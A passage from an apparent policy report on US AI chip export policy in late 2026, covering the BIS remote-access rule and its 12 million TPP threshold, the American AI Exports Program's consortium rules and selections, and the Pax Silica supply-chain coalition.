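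BIS regulates the delivery of the chips according to what the data centre will do with them, but it did not declare cloud computing to be an export. Wiley concludes that the old opinion still applies, but much more narrowly. The new requirement doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

If a Malaysian company orders 5,000 H100s and has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the shipment needs a licence because the rental exceeds the threshold. On the rule's wording, the licence must cover all 5,000 chips, since they are all going into a data centre that serves the developer. If the company instead signs the rental contract a year after delivery, it or its operator needs a licence then. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original export.

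Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption from US export law for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts does not apply here. An operator also can't avoid it by splitting a large customer between neighbouring buildings, because BIS adds up the compute of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one site.

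BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a user sees, because it considers them less of a threat. A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep using American chips in Singapore to suggest clothes. The exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train a language model.

#### Existing customers and the 90 days

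Many data centres were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those that provide more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so whether some of them can comply will depend on how quickly BIS issues licences.

BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions supported these operators, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". That may be why BIS chose withholding future chips as the penalty. The threat works on any operator that wants to expand, whether or not a court would agree that its past rentals broke the law.

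#### Five countries that now need licences

The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The rule came out during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of selling Chinese firms access to American chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export rules.

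Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, provided the seller reports the transactions. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company there would need one. A US owner must still observe the limit on renting to Chinese customers. BIS treats American ownership as a safeguard in itself, and the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

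Together with the older requirements, which the rule restores, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

| Where the chips go | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| China, other arms-embargoed countries, Macau | Every buyer |
| The UAE, Saudi Arabia and other countries on BIS's older lists | Every buyer, including US companies, unless it has validated end user status |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Every buyer without a US headquarters or ultimate parent |
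| Britain, Japan, most of Europe | Only buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Any country outside the US | Any buyer whose data centre will give companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP |

#### Chip designers and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also makes it harder for companies in restricted countries to design their own AI chips and have a foreign foundry make them. BIS had already told foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data centre chip unless someone showed otherwise. There are now fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer and its parent company are. A Chinese designer that can't rent Nvidia chips therefore can't easily have its own chips made in Taiwan instead.

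BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several exemptions and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The repeal does not by itself abolish data centre validated end user status, which a separate rule created in 2024. The loss of the control on weights deserves more attention than it has received, because a developer that sends a leading model's weights to a data centre abroad no longer faces an export control written specifically for weights.

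### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

At about 15,800 TPP each, it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the licensing threshold. Nvidia's GB200 scores about 40,000 TPP per chip, so 300 of them, or just over four standard racks, are enough. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 50,000 such chips, so its operator could rent out only 0.6% of them to Chinese companies before needing a licence.

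| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: compute for companies from arms-embargoed countries without a licence | 12,000,000 | about 760 |
| Diffusion Rule: one buyer's imports in a year without a licence | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: a middle-tier country's allocation through 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |

The threshold is far too low to allow frontier training. A developer running 760 rented H100s at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, it would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The developer could still train small models, adapt larger ones to a particular task, or answer requests from many users.

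It could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies and stay under the limit at every one. That wouldn't help much with training a large model, since connecting the sites would probably make them "linked", but it would work for inference. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, although BIS lists running advanced models among its concerns.

Because BIS set the limit as a fixed amount of TPP, it will also equal fewer chips with each new generation. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. These are the parts most likely to change before a final version.

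### General rules or separate deals?

A general rule's main advantage should be predictability, but that depends on the rule lasting. Under the Diffusion Rule, a cloud company in Warsaw could work out how many chips it might import by 2027 without speaking to anyone in Washington. The rule lasted four months, which left companies that had planned around it no better off than those waiting for a deal. An agreement signed by two governments may well outlast a regulation that BIS can rewrite without notice. The November rule has a clear threshold, but applicants facing case-by-case review have little way to judge their chances, and a country that needs no licence today could need one next month.

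Malaysia's reaction shows how much the rules matter to investors. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what data centres may still provide to third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that Malaysian business leaders wanted guidance and support for the companies affected.

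*Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who said that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen", though this is one anonymous estimate. He added that operators had reserved far more electricity than they yet needed, partly to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. The rule is also not the only cause. Three days before BIS released it, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banks had already halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres.

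An exemption is the fastest way to get chips, because the buyer doesn't have to wait for officials to review a licence application. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt US site costs $550 million, which works out at about $46 million a month. If costs abroad are similar, a Malaysian developer that waits three months for a licence for a site of that size loses nearly $140 million of value that an exempt American competitor nearby would keep. Deals can be announced quickly, but the chips still need licences afterwards, so an announcement is a poor guide to when a data centre will open.

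Deals offer more leverage, because negotiators can ask each country for what it is best placed to give, such as inspectors' access or investment in the United States. But negotiators may accept terms that don't address the security risk. The H200 arrangement brought the US government a quarter of the revenue, which does nothing to stop the buyer from using the chips in ways the United States fears. Other governments also notice who got better terms. A deal with one country can't solve the problem of remote access, since a Chinese customer turned away in Abu Dhabi can try Johor. A limit that applies everywhere handles this much better, which helps explain why the November rule found support in Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step. China's commerce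 ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Deals depend on export rules, however, so the two are not alternatives. Until 19 November a Malaysian or Brazilian company could buy Nvidia chips without a licence, so US officials had no legal means of requiring better security from it. Now they can write conditions into its licence, or offer its government an easier route to chips in exchange for customs checks and prosecutions. The five countries may resent losing licence-free access, but the United States has gained the same bargaining position with them that it already had in the Gulf.

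It has no such position with most of its allies. A British or Japanese company that stays under the limit on Chinese customers can buy as many American chips as it can afford without a licence, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. The Diffusion Rule would have required little more of those two countries at home, but it would have made companies in Poland or India meet US security standards if they wanted to build on a large scale. The November rule limits customers and destinations, and none of its main provisions covers guards, networks or the protection of model weights. In much of Europe and Asia, these security measures now depend on what host governments require and what owners choose to pay for.

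## How does the American AI Exports Program work, and what has it produced?

The American AI Exports Program offers government help to groups of companies that put together complete AI systems for foreign customers. The government promotes the packages it selects, gives their licence applications priority and refers them to federal lenders. US export rules, by contrast, give officials leverage only over buyers who need a licence. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the programme in July 2025, in Executive Order 14320. The department selected the first 33 packages in November 2026, but by early December no sale, loan or licence seems to have been publicly credited to the programme.

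Recent documents call it the American SI Exports Program, after the government's new name for AI.

### Who can put a package together

Commerce published the detailed rules in April 2026 in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Applicants form a consortium, a group of companies that together supply everything in the package. One of them, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must be an American company with no foreign parent and have experience selling abroad. For each part of the package, the company that supplies the largest share by value must also join.

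Suppose a US cloud company wants to offer AI services to hospitals in Brazil. As anchor member, it might bring in a chip maker, a firm that prepares medical records for use by AI, a model developer, a security company and a maker of diagnostic software. The rules set no minimum number of members, so it could also fill several of these roles itself. The proposal goes to an office that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for exporting US AI.

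The cloud company can apply without a Brazilian customer because it is forming a "pre-set" consortium, whose package goes on a menu that US officials show to foreign buyers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) also describes an "on-demand" consortium, which companies form to pursue a specific deal. An on-demand consortium could make a bid like the American counter-offer to Huawei in Egypt.

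A pre-set package must cover five layers, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* explains in plain terms.

| Layer | What it contains | Main limit on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Data centres, cooling, chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | 51% US content is normally enough |
| Data | Tools that collect, clean and label data | No companies from countries of concern |
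| Models | General or specialised AI models | At least 51% US ownership, with some leeway for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for models, data and the infrastructure under them | No companies from countries of concern |
| Applications | Products for uses such as healthcare, farming or government | No companies from countries of concern |

The "countries of concern" are those listed in the 2026 defence authorisation act, including China. The ban covers a company if its main place of business is in one of these countries, or if the government, companies or citizens of one of them own most of it.

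### What counts as American

The International Trade Administration defines US content as value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Officials presume that the hardware layer has enough US content if this makes up at least 51% of the layer's total value. The rule is awkward because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading US-designed chips.

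American servers can therefore make up for Taiwanese chips. Take a $1 billion hardware layer with $600 million of chips at 40% US content and $400 million of servers, storage and cooling equipment at 70%:

(0.40 × $600 million) + (0.70 × $400 million) = $520 million, or 52%

The package passes, although most of the chips' value comes from abroad. If the chips had 35% US content, the package's total would fall to 49%, below the 51% threshold. Officials could still approve it, because that threshold is a presumption and not a strict minimum.

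The rules on Chinese companies are tighter. No consortium member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a country of concern. The rules on parts seem more lenient. Applicants have to disclose hardware from companies in such countries, which implies that an American server maker could still use a Chinese part such as a power supply.

A company that owns a model in the package must normally be at least 51% American-owned. An open-weight model from France can qualify if an American-owned company installs, adapts, secures and supports it, but a Chinese open-weight model can't qualify, whoever runs it. This ban covers only what the consortium sells, so it doesn't stop the buyer from adding a Chinese model later.

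Foreign companies can take a larger role in their home markets. In exceptional cases, the Commerce Secretary can approve a package in which a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supplies the AI model or the largest share of the hardware layer. A Japanese cloud company could do this in a package for Japan, but not in one for Vietnam. The exception gives US officials something to offer a government that wants its own companies involved.

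The press has also used "national champions" for American companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration planned to give more than two dozen US companies that title to help them win business abroad. The home-market exception does not concern those companies.

If a proposal meets the requirements, the Commerce Secretary decides whether it is in the national interest, after consulting the State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy departments and the White House science office. They consider how well the package would advance the executive order's aims, what security risks it carries and how good its cybersecurity is. There is no scoring formula and no cap on the number of packages, which leaves room for unusual proposals. Rejected applicants can revise and resubmit, but a refusal is hard to learn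 from because there is no formula and the rules don't guarantee them an explanation.

### What selection brings

A package that the Secretary selects, or "designates", can receive introductions to foreign officials, a place at government trade events, priority in licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders. Designation doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer, and US officials can still support a competing American bid, including one from outside the programme.

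The value of a faster licence review depends on where the data centre is and who owns it. Designation would do little to speed up the hospital project if the American anchor owned the site, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts US-headquartered companies from its licence requirement for Brazil. If a Brazilian company owned the chips, it would need a licence, and priority review could save months.

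Federal finance is small compared with what the industry already spends. The programme offers referrals to agencies that make their own decisions, chiefly the Development Finance Corporation, which lends to and insures projects abroad, and the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods. IFP puts their combined funding at about $305 billion over six years. That is roughly $51 billion a year, or 8% of the $650 billion that US hyperscalers were expected to invest in AI in 2026. The same money must also cover transport, energy and other projects, and the Export-Import Bank's leaders have signalled that energy and minerals could take all of its remaining $100 billion.

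A federal loan is therefore unlikely to change Microsoft's plans. Insurance against war, expropriation or currency trouble could matter more, because private lenders may not lend in a risky country without it.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The programme has run late from the start. *AI Export Promotion Is Aim of New DOC Program* describes its first step in October 2025, when the International Trade Administration asked technology companies for comments. The executive order had set a deadline of 21 October for inviting proposals, but the invitation opened on 1 April 2026, more than five months late.

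Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials had aimed to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last applicants should have received decisions by about 19 September. The Commerce Department announced its selections on 16 November, about two months later.

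The program chose 33 packages, or 42% of the applications. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial newswire, described them as a first batch, so more may follow. The business software company Salesforce is among those selected, according to Stan (2026). Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that sells AI infrastructure to customers who want control over their systems, announced that it was a "priority team leader", apparently the new term for an anchor member. A company can join several consortia, so the 33 packages may share many suppliers.

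Cailian Press reported that from 30 November companies could apply to pursue specific export opportunities where foreign demand was already clear, which matches the on-demand type of consortium. The first signed deals may well come from this stage because it starts with a customer.

The largest chip agreement announced that month doesn't appear to result from the programme. On 23 November, Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) assigns up to 100,000 of them to QAI, the country's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. It presents the agreement as a deal between governments, like earlier ones in the Gulf, and does not mention the exports programme.

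A rich state that wants tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips can negotiate directly with the Commerce Secretary, so it has little need for the programme's ready-made packages. These should be more useful to a health ministry or a mid-sized company that wants a working system but has few engineers to assemble one.

### Would companies have made these sales anyway?

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned five months before the selections that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They want the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft, meaning the use of trade and finance to serve foreign policy. By that standard, a package merits government help only if the help changes what gets built, where, or on what terms.

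The market was already moving towards the programme's goal. According to IFP, US companies accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025, and directly operated more than a quarter of the sites. Officially listing these companies doesn't show that they will sell more than they would have anyway. Better evidence of extra sales would be a buyer that was leaning towards Huawei but chose an American package after US officials stepped in, or a project that banks refused to finance until a federal agency insured it.

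The rules partly address this concern. Applicants must name their foreign competitors in each target market and state what federal help they want. Their case is stronger where a buyer is choosing between American technology and a rival from a country of concern, and where US support could affect the choice. But applicants do not have to show that the sale would fail without support, and the Secretary can approve a package for any market.

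The rules also give companies little direction on where to sell. Applicants choose their own target markets and can offer a package worldwide. Companies have good commercial reasons to favour rich countries with reliable electricity and familiar laws, so the program could end up with many packages that suit Europe but few that suit Nigeria.

In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that promoting complete American systems strengthens the economy, national security and ties with allies. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the programme, said it would support American jobs and help ensure that new AI infrastructure follows American standards. China is also promoting its own exports. Stan reports that in October Chinese state media said Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their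 models overseas.

A reasonable reply to Winter-Levy and Tawil is that, even if every part of a package was already on sale, a buyer with little technical knowledge may find it much easier to deal with one consortium that US officials have vetted. The programme would have to reach such buyers to have this effect. Buyers in Abu Dhabi already know Nvidia and Amazon, so they would probably benefit less.

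Supporting deals that would happen anyway also uses up officials' limited time. IFP notes that the US government spent a year in high-level talks before its May 2025 AI agreements with the UAE. The government could not do the same with dozens of countries at once.

### Cloud services or chip sales?

IFP sent Commerce nine recommendations in December 2025, four months before the rules came out. The rules meet some of them, at least in part.

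| IFP's proposal | The April 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Count cloud services run by US companies as exports, and ideally favour them | Cloud services count, but get no preference over chip sales |
| Let US companies apply alone | There is no minimum number of members, so a single company apparently can |
| Offer packages of different sizes | Each pre-set package covers five layers, but a customer can buy fewer |
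| Set baseline security measures | Applicants describe their own measures |
| Measure results | The rules contain no measures of success |
| Concentrate federal help on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia | Competition from a country of concern strengthens a case, but any market is eligible |

The preference for cloud services would change the programme most. A US company that sells chips to a foreign owner gives up much of its control over them, and the owner can run Chinese software on them. If the company rents out computing power instead, it can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the chips and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It can also start sooner, often from an existing data centre. IFP adds that Chinese competitors find it harder to win over customers who use an American company's platform and applications as well as its chips.

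Host governments may object to the same features. IFP itself warns that many countries want American technology without depending on the United States, and a supplier could use its power to cut off smugglers against a government ministry too. IFP suggests building data centres inside the customer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. These measures would help with privacy and local legal control, but an American company could still end the service.

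The November export rule moved policy in the direction IFP wanted, though for a different reason. Its exemption for American-owned companies favours US-operated cloud in Brazil and Indonesia, two of IFP's suggested priorities. But it also makes American promises of "sovereign" AI less convincing to Brazilians who want to own the chips.

IFP proposes tracking how soon data centres open, how heavily customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. This would help settle the argument over whether the programme works. Announcements are a poor substitute because announced projects may not open. IFP cites a one-gigawatt project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 that has reportedly stalled. The count of 33 packages is even weaker evidence, because a package is further from a working data centre than an announced site is.

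### How far the cybersecurity layer protects a site

Every package must include a security layer, but the requirement is loose. The anchor member describes how the consortium will protect its software and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will follow. Officials then consider this description as part of their decision.

The rules name two sets of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing risk, from identifying what needs protection to recovering after an attack. The more concrete Special Publication 800-53B groups security controls for federal computer systems into low, moderate and high baselines, which include physical measures such as controlling building entry and keeping visitor records. A consortium that applied the high baseline to a whole data centre would give it substantial protection.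 But the rules don't specify which baseline to use, and they allow a "comparable" framework that suits the target market.

Ordinary cybersecurity also doesn't address much of what worries US officials about overseas data centres. A network can be well defended even if chips have been removed from the building or a customer is renting them under a false identity. Applicants must describe how they will comply with export controls, but the rules set no common standard for checking customers or counting chips, and don't provide for inspections after designation. IFP had asked for customer verification and measures against smuggling in every package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced compute.

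The Qatar agreement has more security requirements, including rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. BIS can impose similar terms on a programme package if the buyer needs a licence. If no licence is needed, site security depends on the consortium's own plan, the sales contract and local law.

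## How is the US trying to secure allied supply chains through Pax Silica?

A company with the export licences it needs may still be unable to open a data centre if the chips, servers or transformers, which come from several countries, arrive late. Pax Silica is the State Department's attempt to bring those countries together. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October 2026. The declaration is non-binding, so signing it commits a government to little. By early December 2026, the initiative had few projects under way.

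### From the mine to the power supply

The supply chain starts with minerals. Copper goes into cables and transformers, and rare earths go into the magnets in cooling fans, pumps and chip-making machines. China mined 69.2% of the world's rare earths in 2024 and the United States 11.5%, according to Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026). China's share of refining, which turns ore into usable material, is even larger. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Other minerals come from more countries. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Australia, Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo alongside China as the main sources of raw materials for chips.

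Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Japanese and American companies make much of the other equipment, such as machines that coat, etch and inspect the silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, uses these machines to make almost all leading AI processors.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base so they can exchange data quickly, and Taiwan leads in this step too. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build the finished chips into servers, often in factories outside Taiwan.

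The site itself needs transformers, which lower grid voltage to a level the equipment can use. China makes the most, although South Korean, Japanese and German companies are also large exporters. Sites that generate their own power usually buy gas turbines from GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany or Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan.

| What the site needs | Leading supplier | Position in Pax Silica |
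|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China | Outside |
| Most advanced chip-making machines | Netherlands | Signatory since June 2026 |
| Processors | Taiwan | Partner, but not a signatory |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Founding signatory |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Partner, but not a signatory |
| Servers | Taiwanese companies | Partner, but not a signatory |
| Transformers | China | Outside, though other large exporters have signed |
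| Gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | All signatories |

One late part can delay the whole site. A six-month wait for transformers would cost a 100-megawatt US site about $275 million, based on the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate.

New members can't easily fix the two largest weaknesses, which are reliance on China for rare earths and on Taiwan for chips. China will dominate rare earths until other countries build refineries, which takes years. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* warned that members depended on outside countries for minerals and that Australia and India could not fill the gap alone. Several mining countries have joined since then, but a new mine helps little if its ore still goes to China for refining. A supply chain agreement also can't prevent a Chinese blockade or attack on Taiwan, though members can reduce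 the damage by building more chip factories elsewhere.

### What signatories promise

The declaration's official text, which Japan published with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to AI models and applications. Its main commitments are:

- to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers
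- to strengthen investment security, which includes checking who buys sensitive companies
- to cooperate in enforcing each country's own rules on sensitive technology
- to address dumping and overcapacity, meaning exports so cheap or plentiful that they drive other producers out of business
- to build trusted networks and data centres
- to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology

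The Pax Silica declaration contains no deadlines, spending targets or penalties. It doesn't name China or define "trusted", so a signatory could put Huawei chips in a government data centre and still argue that it had complied.

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a tougher version of the text. This version refers to "coercive" dependencies and would have signatories build "only" trusted data centres, free from the control of countries or entities "of concern". That would come much closer to a ban on Chinese suppliers. The official Japanese copy leaves this wording out, and the tougher version may be an earlier draft that some governments found too strong.

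Ten governments went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including the materials and know-how needed to make it, especially where the technology could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. They also agreed to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The governments plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. These groups could turn general aims into common rules, but the declaration leaves open how.

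### Who has signed

Accounts disagree about the founding members. NE Global reports that the Netherlands and the UAE signed at the launch, and the Elcano Royal Institute counts both as original members. The State Department's list, which MeriTalk relayed when Qatar joined in January 2026, omits both and names the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Hudson Institute gives the same seven and records the UAE as the ninth signatory, after Qatar. The confusion probably arose because Dutch and Emirati officials attended the launch summit. The Atlantic Council counts eleven signatories at the launch, which matches the seven founders plus the four that had joined by the time it wrote.

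| When | Who signed |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| Spring 2026 | Sweden, the Philippines |
| Around the June 2026 summit | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |
| 23 October 2026 | Paraguay |

The table leaves out a few members, and reports of the June summit differ slightly on the number of new parties. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) puts total membership at 24 in June and 25 by August. Lithuania may be next, as Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reports that it plans to join.

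The Dutch signature matters most for chips because of ASML. The Netherlands had stayed out for months despite repeated American requests. Taiwan, which the United States does not formally recognise as a state, has not signed the declaration, but it backed the initiative in a separate joint statement with the United States and takes part as a partner.

The EU had its own reasons for signing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that this kind of international cooperation will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted a package of measures with that aim, including a new law to strengthen European chip supply. The declaration doesn't specify which dependencies are excessive, so a European government could include dependence on American cloud companies as well as on Chinese refineries.

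In June, thirty-five countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

### Projects and money

On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A single leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion, so $250 million would pay for just over 1% of one. The money could achieve more in mineral processing, where plants cost much less.

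The most developed project aims to speed up trade in AI goods. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes it as a platform for members that ship valuable AI products through Panama. On 12 August the State Department invited applications to build what appears to be the same system, now called the Silicon Highway.

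The system would use cryptography to verify records of each shipment, so customs officers could tell whether anyone had altered them. Software would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to assess each shipment's risk. Qualifying cargo would pass through faster, and inspectors could spend more time on the rest.

This could make some smuggling harder, because a false declaration might conflict with another record. But verified paperwork can't prove what is in a crate, so customs officers would still have to open some. AI chips usually travel by air, so a system that starts with cargo through Panama would probably handle more transformers and cooling equipment than processors, at least at first.

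Companies had eight days to apply. The State Department set a ceiling of $50 million for the pilot in Panama and a possible expansion to other countries, although the public listing showed total programme funding of $0. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a winner or a start date. An award may still have been made, since public records are often incomplete.

Helberg said in IANS's *AI security* (2026) that he wanted "tangible projects". He also named the Foundry School, which will develop a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University. The school addresses a shortage of engineers and technicians, but it will take years to affect the supply of chips. Paraguay's agreement is vaguer. The two governments want to use Paraguayan minerals and hydropower for AI infrastructure, but IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) notes that they named no projects,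 companies or sums.

### What joining changed for the Philippines and India

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host a 16.2-square-kilometre Economic Security Zone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* describes the zone as the initiative's first infrastructure project. It would bring factories and data centres to New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The Philippines is one of the world's largest nickel producers but exports most of its ore unprocessed, so it could gain a great deal from new industry.

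The plan has also met political opposition. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people protested in November. Opponents fear that the project will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people if each uses 150 litres a day at home.

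The Philippines' membership has led to a large proposed project, but also to a dispute that could delay or shrink it. It is too early to say whether the zone will strengthen the supply chain. That depends on which factories open there and whether they make anything that members now buy from China.

Joining Pax Silica changed India's diplomatic standing more than its access to chips. The Atlantic Council notes that India, Singapore and the UAE all objected to being placed in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have kept them at least a generation behind the frontier. But BIS had dropped the rule's chip caps nine months before India joined, so membership didn't remove them.

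Indians also disagreed about what they were joining. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that popular media stressed semiconductors, while some observers expected a group whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department had always presented Pax Silica primarily as an AI initiative. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which gives it a say in the working groups from the start. The Philippines is hosting the largest project but was not among the declaration's ten signatories.

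### A new coalition or a new name?

The United States had already built several coalitions of this kind, which the Atlantic Council sorts into efforts to protect American technology and efforts to promote it. The protective efforts include the Biden administration's 2022 controls on chips and chip-making machines, which it coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands. The efforts to promote it include the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, which the first Trump administration started in 2018 to support communications networks in emerging markets, and the Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration launched in 2022. That year US officials also promoted "Chip 4", a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

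Much of Pax Silica's work overlaps with these efforts, and the Elcano Royal Institute describes the sceptical view that it adds no new policy. NE Global reported that the Minerals Security Partnership was still active and expanding when Pax Silica began. The Atlantic Council says the administration is also planning a trade bloc for critical minerals, and warns that keeping it separate from Pax Silica could repeat earlier mistakes.

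Supporters value Pax Silica for covering the whole supply chain at once. Under earlier policies, a country could be a favoured partner for minerals but face limits on the AI chips it could buy. The Atlantic Council credits Pax Silica with choosing members for what they can contribute, such as Japanese manufacturing or Emirati capital, and reports that at least three members have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* favours the initiative's "hub-and-spoke" structure, in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner in addition to the common declaration. This lets US officials ask Australia for minerals and South Korea for memory chips without every member's consent. It also makes the group depend heavily on Washington, because the members have fewer commitments to one another.

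Controls on chip-making machines are a good test of whether Pax Silica coordinates export policy. The Japanese and Dutch sales to China that Feith criticised were still going on in June 2026, six months after Japan signed. The Netherlands joined only that month, so it had no time to change its policy. If both governments now restrict these sales further, Pax Silica will have helped to protect the American lead in chips. But the 2022 precedent suggests that the United States could have reached such an agreement without a new coalition.

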